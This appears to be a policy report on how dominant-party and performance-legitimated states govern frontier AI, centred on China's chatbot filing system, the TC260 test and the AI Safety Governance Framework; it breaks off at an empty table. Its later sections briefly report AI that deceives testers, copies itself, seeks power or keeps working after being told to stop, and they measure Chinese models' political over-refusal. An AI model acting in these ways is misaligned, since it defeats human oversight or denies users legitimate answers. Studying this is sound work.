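# How Dominant-Party and Performance-Legitimated States Govern Frontier AI

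## Governments that rest on results, and what a safety institution is

China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan all have laws, rules or official guidance for artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that face little formal opposition. Their leaders justify their rule mainly by delivering growth, jobs, public order and security. Political scientists call the acceptance a government earns this way performance legitimacy. AI could strengthen or weaken this legitimacy. Officials hope it will raise growth and improve public services, but they have reason to fear that it will eliminate jobs, spread speech the government does not want or fail in public. China is the only one of the five with developers near the frontier, and the other four deal with AI more as buyers, investors and hosts.

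### Legitimacy from results

Social scientists call a government legitimate when the people under it believe it has the right to rule, whether or not they are correct. The sociologist Max Weber traced this belief to tradition, a leader's charisma or legal rules, and did not treat results as a separate source. Dingxin Zhao does so in *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026), which distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Ideological legitimacy comes from values the state upholds, procedural legitimacy from recognised processes such as regular competitive elections, and performance legitimacy from the state's capacity to provide public goods. Zhao had also written on the subject in 2009, under a title that refers to the Mandate of Heaven, the old Chinese doctrine that an emperor who brought famine and disorder lost his claim to the throne.

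The difference matters most when things go wrong. A bad harvest does not refute a king's hereditary claim to rule, but it embarrasses a government that promised people enough food. The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy* quotes Zhao calling legitimacy based on results "intrinsically unstable" because its promises are concrete.

Huntington (1991), in *Democracy's Third Wave*, used performance legitimacy to help explain why at least 30 countries became democracies between 1974 and 1990. Once most of the world had accepted democratic values, he argued, authoritarian rulers had little to appeal to except success, and economic or military failure then took that away. The same failure does less harm to an elected system of government, because voters blame the people in office and remove them but keep the system. Where one party always wins, removing it would be a revolutionary change, so discontent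 is more likely to lead to protest, and the government will be tempted to suppress it. Huntington wondered whether East Asia's dominant-party systems could survive a long stagnation.

His argument has a mixed record. In 1990 he ranked six of those systems from most to least democratic, in the order Japan, Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. The governing party has since lost power in five of the six. Indonesia's fell after the financial crisis of 1997–98, much as his argument would suggest, but Taiwan's lost in 2000 and Malaysia's in 2018, at elections held while the economy was growing. Singapore's has stayed in office through several recessions. Poor results seem to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a dominant party to lose power.

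Von Soest and Grauvogel (2017), in *Identity, procedures and performance*, tried to measure whether governments of this kind rely on performance more than on anything else. They contacted about 800 country experts and received 276 completed questionnaires, covering non-democratic or partly democratic governments in 98 countries between 1991 and 2010. The experts scored, from 0 to 5, how strongly each government made six claims: that it founded the nation (the foundational myth), that it embodies an ideology, that its leader is exceptional or has inherited the right to rule, that it follows proper procedures, that it provides welfare and security, and that it plays an important role abroad. The average scores by type of regime were as follows:

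| Type of regime | Performance | Procedures | Founding of the nation | Ideology | Leader's person | Role abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3.48 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 3.38 | 3.14 | 2.17 |
| Hegemonic | 3.71 | 3.52 | 3.18 | 2.91 | 3.41 | 2.50 |
| Competitive | 3.35 | 3.75 | 2.59 | 2.55 | 2.70 | 1.79 |
| Electoral democracy | 3.01 | 3.41 | 2.84 | 2.27 | 2.15 | 1.45 |

In this scheme, a closed regime does not choose its executive through a national election with several candidates. Hegemonic and competitive regimes both hold elections, but the winner takes at least 70 per cent of the votes or seats in a hegemonic regime and less in a competitive one. Electoral democracies have broadly free elections but weaker guarantees of pluralism and the rule of law.

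Performance is the leading claim only among the hegemonic regimes. Closed regimes, which include China, put slightly more weight on the story of their founding. The gaps are a few tenths of a point between groups of 19 to 37 regimes, and von Soest and Grauvogel call the analysis exploratory, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, "performance-legitimated" describes an emphasis that many governments share, but hardly ever the only basis on which a government claims legitimacy. The scores also measure only what rulers claim, not whether anyone believes them.

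Rulers can also directly influence whether citizens believe they govern well. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that many recent autocrats survive by convincing citizens, "rationally but incorrectly", that they are competent and public-spirited. They use less violence because it would damage that image. Among authoritarian leaders who lasted at least five years, 62 per cent of those who took power in the 1980s were responsible for more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. Informational autocrats' speeches focus on the economy and public services, and sound more like those of democratic leaders than the threats of older dictators. The danger to such a ruler is an informed minority who can see how well he is really doing, so he must buy them off or silence them. Guriev and Treisman treat Singapore under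 Lee Kuan Yew, its first prime minister, as a pioneer of the model. China fits the model less well because it has an official ideology and very broad censorship.

Huntington and Zhao describe a government that needs good results. Guriev and Treisman describe an autocrat who needs a reputation for good results, and who may put as much effort into hiding a failure as into preventing one. The second case is more worrying for AI safety, which depends on somebody finding failures and telling others about them.

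### One party, a dominant party, a ruling family

China and Vietnam are one-party states, where only the Communist Party may legally hold power. Both parties came to power through revolution and war. Singapore is a dominant-party regime. It holds multi-party elections, but the People's Action Party has won them for decades with the help of rules and resources that favour it. The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. It has no political parties, and the seven rulers choose the president from among themselves.

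Kazakhstan is hard to classify. It resembles the dominant-party regimes in that the president's party wins multi-party elections, but power lies far more in the presidency than in the party. One expert surveyed by von Soest and Grauvogel remarked that procedural mechanisms had covered every move toward autocracy there, and officials spoke of a "Kazakhstani way" of democratisation. In an earlier comparison of post-Soviet countries, *How Do Non-Democratic Regimes Claim Legitimacy?*, von Soest and Grauvogel (2015) found that rulers presented themselves above all as guardians of their citizens' economic well-being. Central Asian rulers combined this with very strong appeals to nationalism, the leader's person and the founding of the state.

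Organisations that rate political systems disagree about how to classify Singapore. In editions published in 2025, V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, classed it as an electoral autocracy, the American organisation Freedom House called it partly free, and the Economist Intelligence Unit called it a flawed democracy. They disagree partly because they measure different things. V-Dem's classification depends on whether elections are free and fair and whether people can speak and organise. The Economist Intelligence Unit also scores how well the government functions, and Singapore's functions well.

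The general election of May 2025 shows how much a regime's classification can depend on whether one counts votes or seats. The People's Action Party won about 65.6 per cent of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats. Its vote share is below the 70 per cent threshold that von Soest and Grauvogel use for a hegemonic regime, but its share of elected seats, about 90 per cent, is far above it. Singapore's leaders have been open about wanting this outcome. Huntington quotes Goh Chok Tong, then Lee's deputy and later his successor, in favour of a system with a few small parties at the edges in which "the mainstream is returned all the time". The term "dominant-party regime" is useful because it describes this pattern without taking a side on whether it is democratic.

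### How much support, and for what

Direct surveys in China regularly find that around nine in ten people trust the central government. This figure is hard to interpret because people who distrust an authoritarian government have good reason not to tell an interviewer.

A list experiment is one way round the problem. Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, ran several on an online sample of 1,602 people in China between April and June 2018. They divided respondents at random. A control group saw a list of four kinds of people (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, the police) and said how many of the four they trusted, without saying which. Another group saw the same list with "the central government" added. Somebody who answers "three" has revealed nothing about the government in particular. But because chance alone decided who saw which list, the two groups should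 trust the four ordinary items equally on average, and any difference in the averages comes from the added one:

share who trust the government = average count with the item − average count without it

If the averages were, say, 2.0 for the shorter list and 2.8 for the longer one, about 80 per cent of the people who saw the longer list must have counted the government. Anyone who trusts everything or nothing on the list reveals their answer about the government, so researchers choose items that few people would trust all or none of, which is why the list includes drug users.

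When asked directly, 90.4 per cent of respondents said they trusted the central government. The list experiment put the share at 76.7 per cent, which suggests that about 14 in every 100 overstated their trust. For local government, the figures were 72.3 and 67.0 per cent. The gap was largest for the removal of the president's term limit that spring. Among respondents who took a side, 59.6 per cent supported the removal when asked directly, compared with 37.0 per cent in the list experiment.

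These estimates are imprecise because they come from subtracting one group's average from another's, and respondents' opinions about neighbours and policemen add noise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for trust in the central government runs from 56.3 to 97.0 per cent, which includes the figure from direct questioning. Earlier list experiments that Nicholson and Huang review found gaps of 4 points in a face-to-face national survey and 25 and 28 points in two online surveys. People who suspect that someone is monitoring their internet use may also be cautious when answering a list, in which case even the lower figure is too high.

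Fear is probably not the whole explanation. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which looks like polite conformity to a social norm. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when told that the Communist Party was behind the survey. On balance, the evidence fits the view that most people in China trust the central government, though the share is well below what people openly report. The evidence is not precise enough to estimate that share to within ten points, and trust in a government is different from support for the party that runs it.

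Where people trust their government, that trust can come from something other than results. Andrew Nathan, in The Strategist's *The dictator’s two dilemmas*, reports that in all but two of the Asian countries surveyed, people with traditional values saw their government as more legitimate, whether it was democratic or authoritarian. Bruce Gilley and a co-author analysed 168 articles published in China on the legitimacy of the regime and the Party, and found that ideology remained a leading strategy for securing it. Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, attributes the regime's survival partly to coercion.

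This objection seriously weakens any claim that citizens obey because the economy grows, but it is less of a problem for a claim about how governments behave. A ruling party that believes its future depends on jobs and order will make policy accordingly, even if its citizens are loyal more out of patriotism or habit. The party's beliefs are also hard to observe, but there is a record of its laws and spending.

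### Four terms for the technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. The frontier moves quickly, so a rule that names particular models soon goes out of date. General-purpose models are also hard to regulate because the same model can translate a contract, write software or explain a disease, and nobody can tell from the model alone what people will use it for.

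Developers make such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters or weights, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the common type of language model a rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens of training data

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. It is a rough guide to danger, though, since better methods get the same ability out of less compute, and a model that spends longer on each answer can do more without any further training.

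An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Researchers can study it closely, and firms and governments can use it without depending on a foreign supplier. However, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. An official can order a company to close an online service, but cannot shut down copies on private machines in the same way, and their owners may have removed the safeguards.

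An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a payment system. A person has to act on a chatbot's mistake before it does much harm, but an agent may already have acted on its own mistake, for example by transferring money. Agents also make it easier to imagine a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it.

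### What a safety institution does

A safety institution is a standing rule or body that tests AI, reports its failures, corrects them or can stop its use. "Standing" excludes the minister who telephones a company and has a chatbot switched off. That may work, but nobody can count on the call next time. Such institutions can serve seven functions:

- Rules before release tell a developer what to do before the public gets a system, for example to register it or assess its risks.
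- In technical testing, specialists measure what a model can do and try to make it misbehave. AI safety institutes, which are public or publicly backed technical bodies, do this for advanced models.
- Incident reporting obliges or allows companies and users to tell an office when something has gone wrong, so that others can avoid the same fault.
- An outside audit puts a company's or agency's own account of its safety work in front of someone it does not control.
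- Courts and legislatures can review a decision after the fact, hear the people it harmed and make officials explain themselves.
- Public criticism comes from journalists, academics, opposition politicians and employees who speak out.
- Somebody must have the power to stop a system, meaning the legal authority and the practical means to suspend or withdraw it.

Liberal democracies, states with competitive elections, independent courts, a free press and legal limits on the government, also have gaps in this list.

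None of these functions can replace another. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to decide welfare claims, and the system rejects thousands of valid ones. The ministry may have exempted itself from the rules before release. A state laboratory may have tested the system competently and reported to the same ministry, which also has the power to switch the system off. If the minister would rather not know about the errors, the rejections can continue even though the testing and the shutdown power both work. The remaining checks are an auditor with a right to publish, a judge, a legislator or a newspaper.

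A strong government with no rivals can write release rules, pay for testing and order shutdowns, perhaps faster than a democracy can. It may or may not handle incident reporting well, since reports may reach engineers in confidence but never reach the public. Audit, review and criticism matter most when the government itself is at fault, and they need people who can say so without losing their jobs or their freedom.

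### Four expectations

If governments of this type act as the theories above suggest, their AI policy should lean in four directions.

A government whose legitimacy depends on growth and good services can be expected to adopt AI fast. It has strong reasons to push the technology into factories, hospitals and its own offices, and no opposition party to slow it down. Fast adoption alone would prove little, because elected governments also want growth. Stronger evidence would be the state itself setting targets, paying for adoption and accepting risks that it might have waited to understand. A costly delay on safety grounds alone would be evidence against this prediction.

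These governments will probably apply their strictest rules where speech or public order is at stake. A chatbot that answers millions of questions a day is a kind of publisher, and a ruler who depends on a reputation for competence will care how its answers portray him. The pressure to control those answers may rise when the economy is weak. In Guriev and Treisman's earlier model, in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, rulers who rely on censorship spend relatively more on censorship and propaganda in difficult economic times. The expectation would be wrong if a government's rules on, say, cyberattacks or loss of control were tougher and better enforced than its rules on political content.

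Fast AI adoption conflicts with the need for order when it puts people out of work. Huntington argued that unemployment hurts a dominant party more than an elected one, because the unemployed cannot vote it out and their grievance persists. This suggests that such a government would intervene when AI threatens employment, through retraining, pressure on employers or limits on dismissal, as China has begun to do. A state like the United Arab Emirates, where most workers are foreigners without a vote or a right to stay, has much less to fear from layoffs and might not intervene.

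The last expectation is that few bodies will be able to contradict the government in public about AI. Experts may advise it often and even bluntly, as long as they do so in private. Guriev and Treisman's informed minority includes the engineers, academics and journalists who would notice a failing system first, and a ruler can offer them positions or make their work difficult. Outsiders cannot see private advice, so public silence is weak evidence that nobody objected. The expectation would be in doubt if a court, auditor or legislature in one of the five countries published a finding against the government's own AI system and the government then withdrew the system.

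## China: approval of AI services before public release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must first test it, report the results to the internet regulator and wait for the regulator to add the service to a public list. Officials call this procedure "filing". It grew out of the system that already controlled what people could publish online, and most of the testing still concerns the content of a chatbot's answers. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the procedure.

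### The regulator and the standards committee

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a Communist Party office and a state agency, is the lead regulator of online content and public AI services. It has local branches, but companies do most of the daily monitoring. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a long-standing arrangement in which companies must find and remove forbidden content on their own platforms, while the CAC watches the companies and can fine them or shut them down. The government has extended this arrangement to AI.

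The CAC's rules are broad, so TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, defines what counts as complying with them. The main technical text for chatbots is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its drafters included companies that have to meet the requirements (Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, SenseTime and Zhipu AI), along with several leading universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

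### Five sets of rules

The CAC began with rules for recommendation algorithms, which select the posts, videos or goods a person sees next. The rules took effect in March 2022. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide for companies by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and sellers may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. A provider must also file its algorithm and assess its safety if the service has, in Pan and Xu's translation, "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a criterion that still determines who must file.

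In January 2023 similar rules took effect for deep synthesis, meaning software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. Both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer it to the public have to file.

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI that April and the final Interim Measures in July. The Measures took effect on 15 August and are still the centre of the system. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires a safety assessment and an algorithm filing before release if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

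Labelling rules have applied since September 2025. According to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc siết AI, xử lý hơn 5,6 triệu nội dung*, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a mark, either visible or embedded in the content. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, adds that a mandatory national standard sets the format of the visible label and the hidden metadata.

The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate human companions. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, a guide by lawyers, explains that the rules apply to a service if it simulates a personality and gives users continuing emotional care, company or support. ABC Color's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA que imitan personalidad* (2026) reports that providers must tell users they are talking to a machine and remind them after two hours of continuous use. Providers may not flatter users excessively,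 encourage emotional dependence or manipulate people into bad decisions. Companion services also face political limits, and the list of forbidden acts in 郭 (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, opens with threats to national security, subversion and separatism.

### What changed between draft and final text

The April 2023 draft rules on generative AI set requirements that no developer could guarantee meeting. Generated content had to be true and accurate, and providers had to vouch for the truth and accuracy of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. Because all language models sometimes invent facts, a strict reading would have kept them all off the market.

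Under the final text, providers are to take effective measures to improve accuracy and data quality, and the draft's three-month deadline is gone. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. The final text keeps the political limits on content but narrows the safety assessment, which the draft had required of every public service, to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people.

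The companion rules followed a similar path from draft to final text. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the safety organisation Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina, compares the draft of December 2025 with the final text of 10 April 2026. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final text covers only continuous emotional interaction and exempts tutoring bots and work assistants. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed at risk of suicide, and a service with millions of users would have found it hard to staff this. The final text instead requires providers to intervene, offer help and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

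However, the CAC made the rules for children stricter. The final text bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, requires parental consent for users under 14, and replaces the single "minor mode" with several modes for different ages.

These changes suggest that companies can get a rule softened when it would be very costly or impossible to follow. The texts do not show who asked for which changes, and some of the pressure may have come from inside the government. The CAC published the 2023 draft alone but issued the final text with six other agencies, including the economic planning commission and the industry ministry, which want the industry to grow.

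Softer rules can still have large effects. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao removed a feature for user-built AI characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would close theirs on the day the companion rules took effect. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*) that companies feared the cost of compliance and could not tell what would count as continuous emotional interaction. Vague wording lets officials decide later what the rules cover, so cautious companies do more than the law requires.

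A professor can evidently criticise the wording of a rule in a newspaper. Scholars have had less success with larger requests, such as a general AI law. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law and Nanjing University have each proposed one. The Nanjing draft would restrict the state's own use of AI and give rights to the people it affects. aisafetychina reports that two articles in state media argued in April 2026 against passing a general law now. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of 40 official documents since 2017, still lists scholars' proposals for such a law but no enacted law. The China University of Political Science and Law also helped to draft TC260's test, which the government adopted. Outside experts seem to have most influence where they help the government carry out a policy it already wants.

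### How a service gets filed

Filing applies to services that people in China can use and that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which takes in almost any general chatbot. A bank that uses a model only among its own staff has nothing to file. For everyone else, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The company works out which procedures apply. A service that runs on its own model needs a full filing. An app that only calls a model somebody else has already filed needs a lighter registration with the local CAC office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, because the company must also file the algorithm with the central CAC.
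2. The company assesses its own service, or hires an outside firm to do so. It goes through TC260's requirements and marks each one as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance sign the report.
3. The company takes the report to the CAC's office in its province. It can admit that it meets the requirements only in part if it explains what it has done and how it will meet the rest. Beijing's office guides companies one-on-one and has cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).
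4. The national CAC completes the filing and publishes the service's name. Its staff do not rely only on paperwork. Pan and Xu quote an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that special CAC teams had audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.
5. The company displays the model's name and its filing number in the product. After important updates it has to repeat its own safety assessment.

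A company that may not launch without a filing will treat the filing as a licence, even though the word suggests a notification. Companion services need a further safety assessment when they launch, when new technology changes them substantially, or when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

TC260 also requires anyone who builds on another company's model to use one that has completed filing. This effectively keeps American models out of public Chinese services unless someone files them.

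The list has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025. The latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps at 31 October 2026. The CAC therefore approved 497 services in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Of the 133 services it added in September and October, three run directly on phones and one is a companion service.

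ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies. The notice also omits how many applications the CAC refused or companies withdrew, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from it.

### The test

TC260's 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Companies have to build a library of forbidden keywords and a bank of test questions, and the document sets different minimums for each group:

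| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the state's image, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | No minimum | 20 |
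| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, privacy, reputation | No minimum | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or counselling | No minimum | 20 |

A company first checks its training data. It must reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", a legal category for undesirable content. It then checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 per cent of them must be free of all 31 risks.

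The tests of the finished model have three pass rates:

- In the content test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank that should hold 2,000 or more. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of the 31 risks. The company checks this by hand, with keywords and with an automatic classifier.
- In the refusal test, it draws at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent.
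- In the over-refusal test, it draws at least 300 questions that the model ought to answer, including questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot with a cautious filter. It passes the content test with 970 clean answers out of 1,000, well above the 900 it needs. It also passes the test of questions it should refuse, refusing 294 of 300 (98 per cent). But it fails the test of questions it should answer, because it refuses 24 of 300 (8 per cent). The filter blocks harmless questions about parliament or an old rebellion because they contain listed words.

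After the company loosens the filter, the chatbot wrongly refuses only 12 harmless questions, or 4 per cent. But it now refuses only 282 of the forbidden ones, or 94 per cent, three short of the 285 required, so it fails the refusal test instead.

The over-refusal test matters politically as well as commercially, because a company could otherwise pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China. The chatbot has to discuss China's political system and history, and its answers have to be acceptable.

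The test has weaknesses even as a check on the risks it covers. The company writes the questions and may also judge the answers. The pass rate in the content test is calculated across all 31 risks together, with no minimum for each. A bank of 2,000 questions might hold only 50 on ethnic hatred, and a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A chatbot that failed all 25 and no others would score 97.5 per cent and pass.

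In April 2025 China issued a national standard on the same subject, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), which took effect that November. It is based on the 2024 document, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both. For the new standard, Tech Jack Solutions lists the same 31 risks, the same 5 per cent limit for training data, and the same minimums of 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the lawyers writing for Mondaq count it among the requirements companies must follow.

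### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu compared Chinese and American models. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked nine models these questions, generally in 100 separate conversations each. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023 and DeepSeek from 2025. The five American models were versions of GPT and Llama 2.

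When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

The results for accuracy are less clear. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within OpenAI's range. In one error, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

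Regulation is the obvious explanation for the refusals, but Pan and Xu also considered others. Chinese models may refuse more often than American ones because they learned from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have shaped. If that were the main cause, asking the questions in English should remove most of the gap. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Chinese developers might also have less money or computing power, or customers who want different things. In that case, their models should do badly on harmless topics too, but the gap narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions.

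The timing also fits. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But this is only one model, from a university project whose makers may have had different priorities.

Training data still play some part. A study in *Nature*, reported by Fortune (2026), found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. Chinese propaganda can therefore reach American models that never went through filing. Training data alone seem less likely to explain why a model would refuse a third or more of all political questions. Regulation is probably the larger cause of those refusals, though Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove this.

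Their figures also describe older models, including three from 2023, which they tested mostly through programming interfaces. The consumer apps can be stricter, and Pan and Xu found that some end and delete a whole conversation after a sensitive question. Filters also block things nobody meant to ban. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. The over-refusal test is meant to prevent such mistakes.

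### Enforcement

The CAC enforces its AI rules largely through campaigns that last a few months. A 2025 campaign led the developer of BaiChuan to stop using questionable data sources and led other companies to improve their filters for political and pornographic content.

A larger campaign began in April 2026. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) describes its first phase, which targeted weak filters, poisoned training data, missing labels and companies that had not filed their models. By July the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other AI products and removed nine datasets. The second phase targeted harmful content made with AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that by September officials had deleted 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Its examples include fake disaster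 footage, celebrities' faces in vulgar videos, disturbing cartoons for children and crude rewrites of classic novels.

The CAC relies on companies between developers and the public for labelling. Huawei's app store now checks whether apps have a filing and label their output, and Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot have tightened their own labelling. The CAC also acted against unlabelled false content in February 2026, according to *人工智能月刊（2026.02.01-2026.02.28）* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. The campaign reports do not give the share of AI-generated content that carries a label, so it is hard to tell how well the rule works.

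All these figures come from the regulator. They are good evidence that it is active, but weaker evidence that people are safer. They mix minor and serious cases, and the reports give only parts of the offenders' names. For apps whose operators refuse to correct faults, Xinhua lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure, but not how often officials used each penalty or how large the fines were. Criminal law can also apply. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊（2026.01.01-2026.01.31）* (2026) notes an appeal hearing in what it calls China's first case of an AI service provider sentenced over pornographic content.

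### Dangerous capabilities and internal use

The procedure is thorough on political speech, discrimination, children and labelling. This fits the expectation that a government of this kind will be strictest about speech and order, although many of the rules protect consumers and children in ways that democratic voters might also demand.

Pre-release testing does much less to guard against models with dangerous capabilities. TC260's 2024 document tells companies to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But none of these dangers is listed separately among the 31 risks, so none has a minimum number of test questions or a pass rate. A company could include questions about nerve gas under terrorism or national security, but it does not have to. Questions and answers also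 reveal little about an AI agent, which can do damage through the tools it uses even when its replies are harmless. aisafetychina reports that TC260 has proposed eight new standards for agents.

Companies do some work on misuse anyway. During the 2026 campaign, according to Xinhua, the developer MiniMax detected and blocked people using AI to write viruses and phishing software. Such blocking is a useful safeguard for an online service, but it does not measure how capable the model would be without it.

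Developers also do not have to file until they are ready to offer a model to the public, so they can first train a powerful model and use it internally for months, for example to write software or do research. The procedure would not cover an accident or theft during that time.

On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued ethics review rules that cover part of this gap. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. However, the developer's own committee can do the first review, and the standards for assessing risk have not yet been written. China deals with loss of control more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from the filing system.

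## China: preparing for loss of control over AI

China's fullest official statement on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that wrote the chatbot test, has published a new version every September since 2024. The latest covers dangers that filing barely addresses, such as models that mislead their testers or keep working after a user tells them to stop. But the Framework is voluntary, and officials have only begun to draft a binding safety standard for AI agents.

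### Three versions in three years

TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, under the CAC's guidance. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, published an English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), whose introduction gives the aim as consensus among governments, companies, research institutes and individuals. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls the framework a "toolbox" rather than a new law. The framework describes the main risks and offers general advice on them.

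This version still described loss of control as a remote possibility. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0, organised by China's national computer emergency response centre, followed on 15 September 2025. The scenario now began with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. Version 2.0 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies loss of control and the abuse of open-source models as growing concerns.

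The advice also became more practical. According to Geopolitechs, Framework 2.0 contains more than 30 measures covering a system's whole life, including activity logs and a way to restore an earlier version of a model. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that this version also introduced principles for grading risks. A week later, TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI security incidents, but they do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

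Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data and technology centre among the drafters. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the versions in a state television interview, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said version 1.0 concentrated on risks inherent in the technology and risks in its application, and version 2.0 added secondary risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics. He said version 3.0 pays more attention to agents because models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025.

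In writing about loss of control, the drafters had also moved from speculating about a future AI in 2024 to describing, in 2026, things that models had already done.

### The dangers in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps all three classes of risk:

| Class | Source of the danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
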